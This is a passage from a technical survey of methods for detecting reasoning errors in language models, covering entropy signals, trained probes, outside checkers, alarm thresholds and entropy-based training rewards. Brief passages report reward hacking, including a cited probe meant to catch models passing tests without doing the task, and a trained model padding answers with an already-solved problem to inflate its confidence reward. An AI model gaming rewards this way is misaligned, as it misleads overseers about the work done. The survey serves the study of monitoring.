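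The study also proposes a correction called MIRA, which raised the AUROC in 68.5% of the tests. MIRA starts at the last step and works backwards, adding to each step's score a discounted share of the adjusted score of the step after it. A live monitor can't use it because the later steps don't exist yet. The correction may also raise the scores of earlier steps just because they come earlier. If four steps all have a score of 0.8 and the discount is 0.9, their adjusted scores are 2.75, 2.17, 1.52 and 0.80. Earlier steps now look sounder, so AUROC will rise if errors are more common later in the solution, even though the original scores did not distinguish between the steps.

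### What entropy does when an error begins

A monitor might do better if it looked for a sudden change. In *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined a distilled DeepSeek model's reasoning traces on competition problems. The model had 1.5 billion parameters. They split each trace at its blank lines and had another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, judge whether each segment was valid, with human checks. They marked the start of an error where an invalid segment followed a valid one. Average entropy rose sharply in the segments where errors began, compared with the segments around them.

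More than 85% of errors began in the first 30% of the trace, which leaves time to act. But the percentage is this high partly because failing traces ran much longer than successful ones. A mistake at token 1,500 is halfway through a trace that ends at token 3,000, but only 15% of the way through if the model continues to token 10,000. The first 30% of that longer trace is 3,000 tokens, so an "early" error can still come after several pages of text.

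Catching the error at the right moment would sometimes help, since in more than 20% of failed traces, at least one new continuation from the last valid segment reached the correct answer. Zhu and colleagues use this in GUARD, which checks the entropy of the first token after each blank line. If that entropy exceeds a chosen percentile of all entropies so far in the trace, the model tries three short continuations and keeps the one with the lowest average entropy.

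This threshold adapts to the model and the problem, but it leads to false alarms in sound traces. If the percentile is the 95th and the first tokens of segments behave like other tokens, the rule triggers at 5% of segments, or five times in a sound trace of 100 segments. The true rate is probably higher, since there are many ways to begin a new step. This is acceptable in GUARD because each alarm adds only a few short continuations. We can't infer from an average spike at the start of errors how many equally large spikes occur in sound reasoning.

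### Shifts between successive predictions

In *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the signal combines entropy with the change in the model's predictions from one token to the next:

instability = Jensen–Shannon divergence + token entropy

The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far two sets of probabilities are from their average. It is 0 if they are identical and 0.69 if they have no tokens in common. A trace's score is its highest instability at any token. On the first 300 GSM8K problems, the score's AUROC was between 0.66 and 0.74 for two models with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters. When the score used only the first 50 tokens, the AUROC was 0.61 for the Qwen model and 0.67 for the Llama model.

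The divergence seems to contribute little. On its own, it had an AUROC of only 0.52 in the Llama model because it was nearly the same for every trace. Chen and colleagues suggest that recording only the 50 most likely tokens may be to blame. A simpler reason is that the divergence can also come close to its maximum when the reasoning is sound. After "7 × 8", a model predicts an equals sign, and after the equals sign it predicts "56", so the two predictions have almost nothing in common. If nearly every trace contains such a moment, the combined score is little more than the maximum token entropy plus a constant.

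Accuracy also varied with when instability peaked. In a separate run of 100 traces from the Llama model, it was 46% when the peak came in the first quarter of the trace and 14% when it came in the second half. The second figure is uncertain because only 14 traces peaked that late, and two of them were correct. The model got about 38% of the problems right in this run but only 12% in the main one, which suggests that the set-ups differed considerably.

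A live monitor can't use the relative position of the peak, because a higher one may come later. An alarm at every early peak would also be of little use, because in this run 54% of the traces with an early peak ended in a wrong answer, compared with 62% of all traces. This is consistent with the finding that most errors begin early, because an early peak may only mean that the model is choosing between several good ways to start.

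Some errors produce no peak in instability. On ReClor, a set of multiple-choice questions on logical reasoning, correct answers tended to show higher instability than wrong ones. Chen and colleagues attribute this to answers that are wrong but stable throughout.

### Predicting at token 50 that a run will never finish

A trace that fails by running into the token limit may have no single wrong step to find. Oladri and colleagues tried to predict these failures from the first 50 to 300 tokens of 200 AIME solutions. A probe on the hidden state had an AUROC of 0.615 at token 50. A classifier based on entropy, repeated phrases and token count had an AUROC of 0.541. Waiting longer didn't help, and at token 150 the best of the 28 layers reached only 0.608.

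Even these figures may be too high. The researchers subtracted any AUROC below 0.5 from 1, so 0.45 became 0.55. This would raise the average AUROC of a useless score from 0.5 to about 0.53 if they applied it to the overall result, or to about 0.58 if they applied it to each of their five test groups. The probe's lead over the simpler classifier fell just short of statistical significance across the nine positions tested (p = 0.063).

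The problem's number in the competition would probably have been a better predictor. AIME problems tend to get harder from 1 to 15, and the correlation between problem number and whether a run finished was 0.43 in absolute value. For normally distributed scores, that corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.75. The problem number is also available before the model writes anything.

An operator could use the probe at token 50 to stop runs, with a false-positive rate of 20%. If its scores follow normal distributions, it would stop about 25 of the 76 runs that never finish and 25 of the 124 that would otherwise finish. This would save roughly a quarter of all tokens but lose about 24 of the 117 correct answers. Stopping 50 runs at random would lose about 29.

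### When errors are rare

Most of these tests contain many errors, which makes alarms look more reliable than they would be for a model that is usually right. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 5% are wrong, and a monitor has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 20%:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 50 wrong answers | 40 | 10 |
| 950 right answers | 190 | 760 |

Only 40 of the 230 alarms are correct, a precision of 17%. To make half of the alarms correct at the same recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 20% to about 4%. If half of the 1,000 answers were wrong, the original monitor would flag 400 wrong answers and 100 right ones, a precision of 80%, but its AUROC would be the same.

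Errors are even rarer when the monitor judges individual steps. If every answer has 20 steps, the 950 right answers contain 19,000 correct steps (assuming no right answer contains a mistake). A false-positive rate of 2% per step would produce 380 false alarms on those steps, compared with at most 50 correct alarms, one for the first error in each wrong answer.

### A high AUROC with several warnings per episode

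*Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) shows how large the gap between ranking and alarms can be. The study monitors OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In a simulator, the robot completed 57 of 100 tasks with normal images and 17 of 100 when a black rectangle covered part of the view.

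The researchers trained a probe on the activations of one feed-forward layer to recognise the last 20 steps before a failure, but tested it on recognising the last 15. In that test, its AUROC was 0.972 among the steps of failed episodes with the black rectangle. They set the alarm threshold at the 95th percentile of the probe's scores in undisturbed episodes, which led to an average of 3.32 warnings per undisturbed episode.

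Both results can be true because they concern different things. The AUROC compares steps within failed episodes, so successful episodes don't affect it. The threshold limits the share of steps above it, but an episode has many steps, so a few separate moments above it are enough to trigger several warnings. Some warnings may have been justified, since the robot also failed in many undisturbed episodes. But the researchers counted warnings in the same episodes they had used to set the threshold, so new episodes could produce more.

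The trained probe's AUROC fell from 0.972 to 0.689 when the camera image was shifted instead of partly covered by a black rectangle. Even the 0.972 may be optimistic, because the training and test episodes started from the same positions. Mahato and Ren also tried a simpler score, which measures how far the activations lie along the line from the average successful episode to the average failed one. Its AUROC was 0.654 with the black rectangle and 0.635 with the shifted image, so the trained probe's advantage shrank from 0.318 to 0.054.

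### Repeated checks

Suppose each correct step has a 2% chance of triggering a false alarm, independently of the others. The chance of no false alarms in 50 steps is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%, so 64% of correct 50-step traces trigger at least one. If neighbouring steps have similar scores, false alarms tend to cluster and affect fewer traces. If the steps are independent, limiting false alarms to 5% of these traces would require a rate of about 0.1% per step, and a threshold that strict would miss many real errors.

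One remedy is to set the threshold for whole traces. An operator collects 99 sound traces, records the highest score in each, and uses the 95th of these values in ascending order as the threshold. A new sound trace of the same kind then has at most a 5% chance of exceeding it at any step. This holds however similar the steps within a trace are, because each trace counts only once. The method is a simple form of conformal prediction, and its guarantee no longer holds if the monitor later receives other kinds of problems.

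A sequential test instead combines evidence across steps. Suppose a metric is high at 10% of sound steps and at 40% of steps after an error. A running total starts at 1. Each high value multiplies it by 0.4/0.1 = 4, and each low value multiplies it by 0.6/0.9 = 0.67. The alarm goes off when the total reaches 20. While the reasoning is sound, the factors average 1, so by Ville's inequality the chance that the total *ever* reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the trace. Two high values in a row at the start raise the total only to 16, but a third raises it to 64 and triggers the alarm.

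The guarantee holds only if the chance of a high value is 10% at every sound step, whatever came before it. If high values tend to follow each other, or if harder problems have more of them, the test will raise too many false alarms. The test can also become slow to raise an alarm. After 50 sound steps, five of them with high values, the total is about 0.00001, and it would take eleven high values in a row to reach 20.

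CUSUM, a standard method for detecting changes, solves this by never letting the total fall below 1. It can therefore react quickly to a late error, but it now limits how often false alarms occur rather than the chance of one over a trace of any length. With a threshold of 1,000, a sound trace would run for at least 1,000 steps on average before the first false alarm. In the example, an alarm at that threshold would take five high values in a row.

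Researchers have started to apply sequential methods to neural networks' internal signals, but the results for reasoning are not yet convincing. Chen and colleagues applied CUSUM to their instability signal. It rarely raised an alarm at their settings, while a detector that reacts to sudden jumps often did. The resulting alarms predicted wrong answers less well than the signal's peak height did. For robots, FAIL-Detect (2025) fits a sequential detector to uncertainty scores without examples of failure. Mahato and Ren, who describe it, caution that conformal guarantees don't automatically hold when data are dependent over time or conditions change.

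Sequential tests work best when an error causes a lasting change in the metric. Zhu and colleagues found that 43.5% of the traces they examined contained exactly one invalid segment. If entropy rises only in that segment, a test that requires several high values will miss it.

### Running costs

Measures based on attention can add substantial computing time even though the model computes attention anyway, because fast implementations calculate the attention shares in small blocks and don't keep them. In the curvature study by Kim and colleagues, getting the model to return the shares and averaging them over heads added 14.6 milliseconds to a forward pass of 118 milliseconds. Computing the curvature added another 6.8 milliseconds, for a total increase of 18%. These figures don't include the time needed to compute the spectral measures.

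Memory is a tighter limit. The researchers measured these times on random inputs with a 24-gigabyte graphics card. For the models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, texts longer than about 1,500 tokens did not fit in its memory, because the number of attention shares grows with the square of the text's length. A reasoning trace of 15,000 tokens has a hundred times as many as one of 1,500. A monitor for long traces would have to process the shares layer by layer and discard them, or consider only part of the text.

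Responding to an alarm can take far more computation than calculating the metric. In the example with 1,000 answers, suppose each alarm triggers a second check that takes as much computation as the answer itself. The 230 checks add 23% to the total computation, whereas checking every answer would add 100%, and they could catch up to 40 of the 50 errors. If each alarm discards the answer instead, 190 right answers are lost along with 40 wrong ones.

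## Do trained probes and outside checkers do better than hand-designed formulas?

Trained probes and outside checkers do better than hand-designed formulas, provided the probes have enough labelled examples from the model they monitor. In the most direct comparison on the same reasoning steps, token entropy, a hand-designed formula, did only slightly better than guessing, while a trained probe and a separate checking model did far better. But a probe needs thousands of labelled examples for each model, and an outside checker requires running a second model. Formulas avoid most of this work, although few need no labels at all.

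### How a correctness probe is built

To build a probe, researchers collect reasoning traces from a model and label each step or answer as right or wrong. They record the hidden state at a fixed place, such as the last token of each step, and fit a small classifier to these examples. Then they test it on new problems. The simplest version is

probability of being correct = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

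where h is the hidden state, w contains one weight for each of its entries, and b is a constant. Fitting the classifier sets w and b.

The weights let the probe use the direction of the hidden state, which many formulas discard. Suppose a hidden state has two entries and is close to (3, 1) for right answers and (1, 3) for wrong ones. Both vectors have a norm of 3.16, and the larger entry holds 90% of the energy in both, so a formula based on norm or sparsity gives them the same score. A probe with weights of 1 and −1 computes sums of 2 and −2, which give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. The same weights may be useless in another model, where the entries have different meanings.

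A linear classifier with 3,584 weights can also overfit easily. It can fit almost any set of labels for 100 hidden states, even random ones, so only its results on new problems are evidence that it works. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) puts all hidden states from one question in either the training set or the test set, because states from the same trace are strongly correlated.

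Testing a probe on new problems doesn't reveal a confound that those problems share with the training data. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026), a probe distinguished deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning with 100% accuracy, but differences in task format explained the entire result.

### Checking intermediate answers

Reasoning models often reach an answer, doubt it and try again. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether a trained probe could identify which of these intermediate answers are correct from the model's hidden states. They split traces at words such as "wait" and "alternatively". They then used another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to extract the answer from each part and compare it with the true one. The probe read the last layer's hidden state at the end of each part. It was a small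 neural network with at most one hidden layer, and in many cases a linear classifier worked best.

The researchers trained separate probes for six reasoning models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, using up to 1,000 problems from each of four datasets. These are the AUROCs for a distilled DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters. KnowLogic is a set of multiple-choice logic questions.

| Probe trained on | Tested on GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
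|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| MATH | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

The probes transfer well between GSM8K and MATH but poorly from maths to logic. Even the probe trained on logic does worse on logic than on maths, so the poor transfer seems to be partly because correctness is harder to read from the hidden states on logic questions. Transfer within maths can also fail. A probe trained on MATH had an AUROC of only 0.55 on GSM8K for QwQ-32B, another of the six models.

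A threshold transfers to a new dataset less well than a ranking does. The probes were usually well calibrated on the dataset they were trained on, with an average gap of 0.10 or less between predicted probability and actual accuracy in 21 of 24 combinations. The gap was 0.25 to 0.31 when the three probes in the table were tested on AIME, though these results are rough because the test had only 30 problems.

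The probe for the 8-billion-parameter model would be a useful but far from reliable alarm on MATH. Its published precision and recall imply that it catches about 60% of the wrong intermediate answers and flags 12% of the right ones. Zhang and colleagues instead used it to stop the model once an answer looked right. With a threshold of 0.85, this saved 24% of the tokens and barely changed accuracy (88.2%, against 88.6% without early stopping).

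The probe can also predict whether an answer will be correct before the model has finished it, but less accurately. Its accuracy was about 65% after the first tenth of a part's paragraphs and 79% at the end. About 77% of the intermediate answers in the training data were correct, so always predicting "correct" would have had similar or better accuracy. AUROC is a better measure here, and it also rose towards the end.

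### Probes, entropy and checkers on the same steps

Zhang and colleagues did not compare their probes with entropy, but *ReProbe* (Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025) compares its probe with both entropy and process reward models, which score each step from the text. The probe is a small transformer with fewer than 10 million parameters. Its strongest version takes as input the hidden states from all layers at every token of a step.

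The researchers trained the probe on about 32,000 solutions to maths problems. Either DeepSeek-R1 or the monitored model labelled the steps. The labelling model saw the reference answer, so even self-labelling requires problems with known answers. DeepSeek-R1 also labelled the test steps, and agreed with human annotators on 87% to 99% of them, depending on the dataset.

The results are areas under the precision–recall curve (PR-AUC), roughly the average precision over all levels of recall. Random guessing gets a PR-AUC of about the share of steps that are faulty, whereas it gets an AUROC of 0.5. The table gives averages for Qwen3-8B on three maths tests and on five tests of planning and general knowledge, which the probe had not seen in training.

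| Method | Maths | Planning and knowledge | All eight tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.129 | 0.368 | 0.278 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.173 | 0.390 | 0.309 |
| Probability of the step as written | 0.174 | 0.418 | 0.326 |
| Semantic entropy, ten extra samples per step | 0.182 | 0.409 | 0.324 |
| Best process reward model (Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B) | 0.514 | 0.595 | 0.565 |
| ReProbe, self-labelled | 0.498 | 0.667 | 0.604 |

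None of the formulas does much better than guessing. The probe roughly matches the best process reward model on maths and beats it on the other tasks. The version trained on DeepSeek-R1's labels did slightly worse (0.582), so the probe's success doesn't depend on learning DeepSeek-R1's labelling habits. A linear version trained on single-token labels scored 0.458, so most of the advantage over entropy doesn't require the more elaborate design.

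The probe's lead over process reward models is less consistent when other models do the reasoning. When Qwen3-32B reasoned in its usual free-form style, the probe scored 0.585 and the best process reward model scored 0.613. On GSM8K, the scores were 0.535 and 0.930. The paper calls the probe competitive with or stronger than process reward models in this setting. That is true of its average on new kinds of task (0.558 against 0.532) but not of maths.

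Detecting faulty steps doesn't necessarily help to choose better answers. The much smaller Qwen3-1.7B wrote ten free-form answers to each question, and each method picked one. Average accuracy was 60.6% with either the probe or the probability of the text, and 60.5% with entropy. The best process reward model reached 63.0%, while a single answer was right 52.8% of the time. One possible explanation is that the probe partly measures the difficulty of the question, which is the same for all ten answers.

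### Predictions from the first few tokens

Question difficulty probably also explains some early predictions. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that after only eight tokens of reasoning, a linear probe could predict whether the final answer would be correct, with an AUROC above 0.80. Entropy and length together reached 0.59, and the probe's lead widened to 0.39 after 32 tokens. After eight tokens, a model has hardly started to reason, but its hidden state already contains a lot of information about the question.

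*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* compares a probe with a text classifier after 48 tokens, using only logic problems for which the model had not yet stated an answer. The probe had an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.641 for a classifier based on the words in the prompt and reasoning, and 0.515 for token log-probabilities. Only 45 of the 412 answers were wrong, so the exact values are uncertain. The paper also reports that the hidden states did not outperform every text-based method when it compared answers to different questions. A probe should therefore have to outperform a simple text classifier as well as entropy.

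### What outside checkers need

The two main kinds of outside checker are critic models and process reward models. A critic model is a general language model prompted to find mistakes in a solution. A process reward model is trained specifically on labelled steps. The labels can come from human annotators, or from a program that has a model complete the solution many times from each step and counts how often it reaches the right answer. *Math-Shepherd*, one of the models in Ni and colleagues' comparison, uses labels of the second type.

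Training a model to check reasoning improves results on ProcessBench. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) trains a checker without labelled steps, using a language model's ability to evaluate solutions. On a scale of 0 to 100, the trained checker scored 8 points higher than a critic model on GSM8K and 14 points higher on OlympiadBench. The critic was weakest on faulty solutions, particularly in the harder sets, and a critic that misses most errors would be a poor monitor even if it recognises sound solutions.

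Some outside checkers also need labels to set a threshold. For several process reward models, *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) chose the threshold with the highest score on ProcessBench's MATH problems. For some models, *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) used the GSM8K part to choose both the threshold and the method of judging a step. The scores on those parts are therefore somewhat optimistic, for the same reason as the scores from tuned thresholds in *Geometry of Reason*.

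A process reward model can check any model's text, whereas a probe needs new training for each model, but the process reward model takes more computation. Ni and colleagues measured 13 to 14 seconds for their probe on 500 MATH solutions and 34 seconds for the best process reward model, not counting the time to write the solutions. They report speed-ups of up to 25 times over other checkers, but part of that comes from slow software, since one checker with only 1.5 billion parameters took more than eight minutes. The difference in memory is clearer. At two bytes per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter checker takes up about 14 gigabytes, and the probe takes up at most 20 megabytes.

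Training the probe took about 4 hours on a GH200 processor. The version that reads attention took about 32 hours because it can't use fast attention implementations. The paper gives the cost of labelling as about $200 per model in one place and over $2,000 in another.

The two methods can also be combined. Ni and colleagues relied on the probe for steps it classified as safe and sent only the rest to a process reward model. On MATH, this avoided about 56% of the checks with no loss in PR-AUC (0.585). With the same threshold for safe steps, the combination did worse than either method alone on university-level proofs, scoring 0.234, compared with 0.260 for the probe and 0.301 for the process reward model.

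### A critic inside the model

Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026), in *Actionable Hallucination Detection*, propose a method between a probe and an outside checker. Their Latent Critic is an adapter, a small set of extra weights that runs alongside the original model and shares most of its computation. After the model writes a command for an outside tool, the critic writes a short verdict that names any value the user never provided, such as a made-up travel date. Such a value isn't the same as a reasoning error, but the study gives a rare comparison of all the main kinds of monitor. The external judge is a separate 4-billion-parameter model that saw the same training examples but reads only the text. These are the results for Qwen3-4B:

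| Method | AUROC, tasks like those in training | AUROC, tasks from another source | Invented values caught with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.674 | 0.485 | 1.9% |
| Linear probe | 0.782 | 0.616 | 3.8% |
| External judge | 0.915 | 0.884 | 28.3% |
| Latent Critic | 0.966 | 0.925 | 38.7% |

The last column is for tasks like those in training. The researchers tested entropy and the probe on an easier version of the task, without commands that used the wrong tool, and both still scored low. On tasks from another source, simply checking whether the value appeared in the conversation had an AUROC of 0.731, higher than either entropy or the probe.

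The adapter changes the hidden states, which a plain probe can only read as they are. A linear probe trained on the changed states had an AUROC of 0.944 on familiar tasks and 0.915 on unfamiliar ones. This suggests that the original model contained the information, but not in a form that a linear probe could read reliably across tasks.

The critic added 58 milliseconds per command in one set-up, compared with 884 for the external judge. On the longest tenth of outputs, the critic's AUROC dropped to 0.865 and the judge's to 0.803, but there were only 31 such outputs, too few to establish which method is better on long text. In a second model, the critic's AUROC was 0.926 on familiar tasks but only 0.649 on tasks from another source, about the same as the judge's 0.630. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh report that detection fails when the model gets stuck in a loop, which they attribute to disordered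 hidden states.

Companies are beginning to promote probes for large-scale monitoring. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes designed to detect reward hacking, in which a model passes the test of its work without doing the task. Goodfire, which studies the internals of neural networks, says the probes work in real time and catch cases that monitors reading the reasoning text miss. These are the company's own claims. The results also don't show how well such probes would detect reasoning errors, because a model can reward hack without making any.

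### How label-free are the formulas?

Supporters of hand-designed formulas argue that they need no labelled traces, have fewer ways to overfit, and can be applied to a new model immediately. In the curvature study by Kim and colleagues, ReProbe's design did no better than spectral measures when trained on fewer than 100 solutions, which gives some support to the argument about overfitting.

However, many supposedly training-free metrics still depend on labels. The spectral measures in *Geometry of Reason* need them to choose a layer and a threshold, CoE-R needs them to choose a direction for each model, and the movement scores of Vilas and colleagues need them to choose a threshold.

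Even these few choices leave room for overfitting. Suppose a researcher tests a useless formula on 50 right and 50 wrong answers in each of 28 layers, then keeps the best layer and direction. If the layers were independent, the best AUROC would typically be about 0.63. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the real figure would be lower, but still above 0.5. A linear probe with thousands of weights could reach 1.0 on the same 100 answers, so formulas overfit less.

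A few methods set their thresholds without labels. *Deep Think with Confidence* uses the model's other attempts at the same problem, and GUARD compares each entropy value with earlier ones in the same trace. But an operator still needs traces with known errors to measure how many errors the monitor misses and how often it interrupts sound reasoning. A few hundred traces may be enough for a formula with one threshold.

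An operator who has collected those traces can also use them to train a simple probe. Goodfire started with little more than a formula, the difference between the average hidden states of two groups of examples, much like Mahato and Ren's simpler score for robots. Fitting it only requires computing the two averages, but it still uses the direction of the hidden state.

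## What happens when a metric is moved to a new model or used as a training target?

A monitor's threshold can become useless in another model even if the metric still ranks answers well, because typical entropy depends on training and sampling settings. Rewarding a model for low entropy is a bigger problem because it makes the model more confident in its wrong answers, though it can also raise accuracy for a while. Test results differ on how well confidence separates right from wrong answers after this training.

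### The same ranking can need a different threshold

Suppose two models each answer six questions, and model B's entropy is always half of model A's:

| Model | Entropy of right answers | Entropy of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.60 | 0.50, 0.80 |
| B | 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30 | 0.25, 0.40 |

In both models, the wrong answer has higher entropy than the right one in seven of eight pairs, so the AUROC is 0.875. A monitor with a threshold of 0.45 nats catches both of A's errors but also flags one right answer. The same threshold flags nothing in B. A threshold of 0.225 nats would work for B, but it would flag three of A's four right answers.

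Real shifts can have larger effects. In Liu's test of Mistral-7B, preference training lowered entropy so much that a threshold set on the base model would flag almost no answers afterwards. If the values follow normal distributions, a threshold that flags 20% of the final model's answers would flag about 79% of the base model's.

Even a modest change in the weights can have this effect. In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) averaged the weights of a base model and its instruction-tuned version in different proportions. Entropy was 0.812 in the base model and 0.377 in the tuned one. With the tuned model making up only 20% of the average, entropy had already fallen to 0.436, but at 5% it was 0.828, slightly above the base model. An operator therefore can't infer the new entropy level from how much the weights have changed.

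One solution is to set the threshold by rank, for example by flagging the 20% of the new model's answers with the highest entropy. This requires no labels, but it assumes the new model makes about as many errors as the old one. If only 5% of its answers are wrong, at least three quarters of the alarms will be false. Ranks also don't help if the metric changes direction, as CoE-R did between two models.

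A metric's pattern over time may transfer to a new model better than its absolute level. Liu cites a detector called HALT that treats the log-probabilities of successive tokens as a time series and generalises across models with 360 million to 70 billion parameters. This doesn't show that a fixed entropy threshold would transfer.

### Sampling temperature changes entropy too

Temperature controls how randomly a model picks tokens. The program divides each token's score by the temperature before applying softmax, so a low temperature concentrates probability on the most likely tokens. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 at a temperature of 1, lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes them to about 0.99 and 0.01 and reduces entropy from 0.33 to 0.07 nats.

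Temperature can also reverse which of two predictions has the higher entropy. Suppose one prediction is split 0.6 to 0.4 between two tokens, and another gives 0.85 to one token and 0.003 to each of fifty others. At a temperature of 1, their entropies are 0.67 and 1.01. At 0.5, they are 0.62 and 0.01, because the fifty unlikely tokens lose almost all their probability. A monitor can avoid both effects by computing entropy before the temperature is applied, but temperature still affects which tokens the model writes, and through them its later predictions.

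Semantic entropy has no such workaround, because it depends on the sampled answers. On TruthfulQA, Liu found that all samples fell into one group for 62% of questions at a temperature of 0.3 and for 38% at 1.5. A monitor that flags any disagreement would therefore flag 38% of questions at 0.3 and 62% at 1.5.

### How a reward for confidence works

In a common form of reinforcement learning called GRPO, the model writes several answers to the same problem and a program scores each one. The program subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes answers that scored above the average more likely and those that scored below it less likely, while a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. For maths, the score is usually 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one.

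*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang et al., 2025) replaces this score with self-certainty, which is high when the model's next-token probabilities are far from uniform. If four answers have self-certainties of 18, 16, 15 and 15, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives 1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82. Training then makes the most confident answer more likely, whether or not it is correct.

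Zhang and colleagues prove that rewards for low entropy, high self-certainty or high mean log-probability all reduce entropy. For the last two, the proofs use a simplified model in which every option has its own adjustable score. Maximising self-certainty then changes an option's score in proportion to

option's probability − 1 / number of options

Suppose four options have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The changes are proportional to 0.15, 0.05, −0.05 and −0.15. With a step size of 2, the probabilities become 0.48, 0.29, 0.16 and 0.07, and entropy falls from 1.28 to 1.19 nats.

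### Why accuracy can rise while the metric stops working

Concentrating probability improves accuracy when the model's favourite answer is usually right. Suppose a model faces 100 problems with three candidate answers each:

- On 60 problems, it gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 and the two wrong ones 0.2 each. The answer entropy is 0.95 nats.
- On the other 40, it gives a wrong answer 0.4, and the right answer and another wrong one 0.3 each. The answer entropy is 1.09 nats.

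With one sampled answer per problem, the model gets 48 right on average, and entropy detects the errors with an AUROC of 0.64. If training moves all the probability to the most likely answer for each problem, the model gets 60 right. But entropy is then zero for every problem, so it can no longer distinguish wrong answers from right ones, and its AUROC falls to 0.5.

Real training usually stops before entropy reaches zero, so the ranking may survive at lower entropy, as it does in model B above. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, an overview from August 2026, gives two conditions for a reward based on low entropy to be informative: the base model must already give good solutions enough probability, and its confidence must correlate with correctness on the target problems. An entropy monitor depends on the same correlation, which training on this reward can weaken or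 eliminate.

### What these rewards achieve

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 MATH problems, once with rewards for correct answers and once with rewards for self-certainty:

| Test | Before training | Reward for correct answers | Reward for self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 67.3% | 82.6% | 79.2% |
| MATH500 | 54.4% | 63.6% | 61.2% |
| CRUXEval (code reasoning) | 23.6% | 34.1% | 41.6% |
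| LiveCodeBench (code generation) | 9.3% | 8.5% | 15.3% |

Training on self-certainty did nearly as well on maths and better on code, although it used no correct answers. Part of the gain from such training can come from learning to respond in the expected format. Before training, Qwen2.5-1.5B often produced repetitive nonsense and solved 0.2% of GSM8K problems; afterwards, it solved 71.1%. The method failed on the base version of Llama-3.2-3B, whose accuracy stayed near zero.

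In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used low entropy as the only training reward. Their 7-billion-parameter Qwen model matched or beat versions trained on 60,000 labelled examples. They also reduced entropy without training, by adjusting token scores during generation. A monitor that reads the adjusted probabilities would need a new threshold even though the model's weights are unchanged.

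In *One-shot Entropy Minimization*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) raised the MATH500 accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 53.0% to 78.8% by training it on one problem for ten steps. They call the problem unlabelled, but they chose it because the model's answers to it varied most between right and wrong, and measuring that requires the correct answer. Results also differed by up to a factor of two between random seeds. Llama-3.1-8B's average over four maths tests rose from 23.6% to 24.3% at best. Such a short training run probably teaches the model little maths and mostly makes it use what it already knows more consistently.

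### Why the gains stop

After about ten steps, entropy kept falling in Gao and colleagues' experiment, but accuracy began to fall too. Zhang and colleagues found a similar turning point at around 20 steps. They also sorted Qwen2.5-3B's MATH500 responses by correctness and format:

| Training step | Right, correct format | Right, wrong format | Wrong, correct format | Wrong, wrong format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
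| 0 | 260 | 31 | 169 | 36 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 204 | 2 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 233 | 2 |

The early improvement came entirely from formatting. The number of right answers in any format fell from 291 to 289 by step 20, and to 261 by step 40. (The paper gives 235 for step 40, apparently with the totals for right and wrong answers swapped.) Errors also became harder to spot. A simple program can detect a wrong format, but the share of wrong answers with one fell from 18% before training to 1% by step 20.

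A reward for low entropy also discourages high-entropy words such as "but" and "wait". Their frequency fell by more than a third in Qwen3-1.7B over 80 training steps. Accuracy later declined, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to models becoming overconfident and settling on a first idea too quickly.

The decline isn't inevitable, since a Qwen model with extra maths training kept improving in Zhang and colleagues' tests. Zhao and colleagues found that accuracy stayed near its peak through two passes over the data when they rewarded self-certainty, but declined steadily when they rewarded low entropy. Both teams used the same training problems, so different prompts or training settings may explain why their self-certainty results differ.

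### Higher scores without better reasoning

In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues used a fixed copy of the base model to calculate self-certainty. After about 100 updates, the model being trained began to add a second, already solved problem to its answers. The extra text was easy to predict, so it raised the average score without improving the solution. Responses became much longer and accuracy collapsed. This didn't happen when the model being trained calculated the score itself, because the score changed along with the model.

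Other rewards failed in different ways. When rewarded for low entropy, Qwen2.5-1.5B eventually wrote the same character whatever the prompt. Rewarding the total log-probability made answers very short, because each additional token lowers the total. Rewarding the mean log-probability encouraged long answers instead.

*Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025) tries to reduce the risk of such failures when training a model for low semantic entropy. It leaves out questions with very high entropy, where the most common answer is unreliable, and those with very low entropy, where further training could cause overconfidence. Questions with moderate entropy remain, and training may make the model confident in its wrong answers to them.

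### Rewarding drops in entropy

*ERR+* rewards drops in token entropy rather than low entropy itself, and only when the final answer is correct. It adds up the drops from one thinking token to the next, after subtracting 0.01 from each to filter out noise:

score = sum of the entropy drops / ln(number of thinking tokens + 1)

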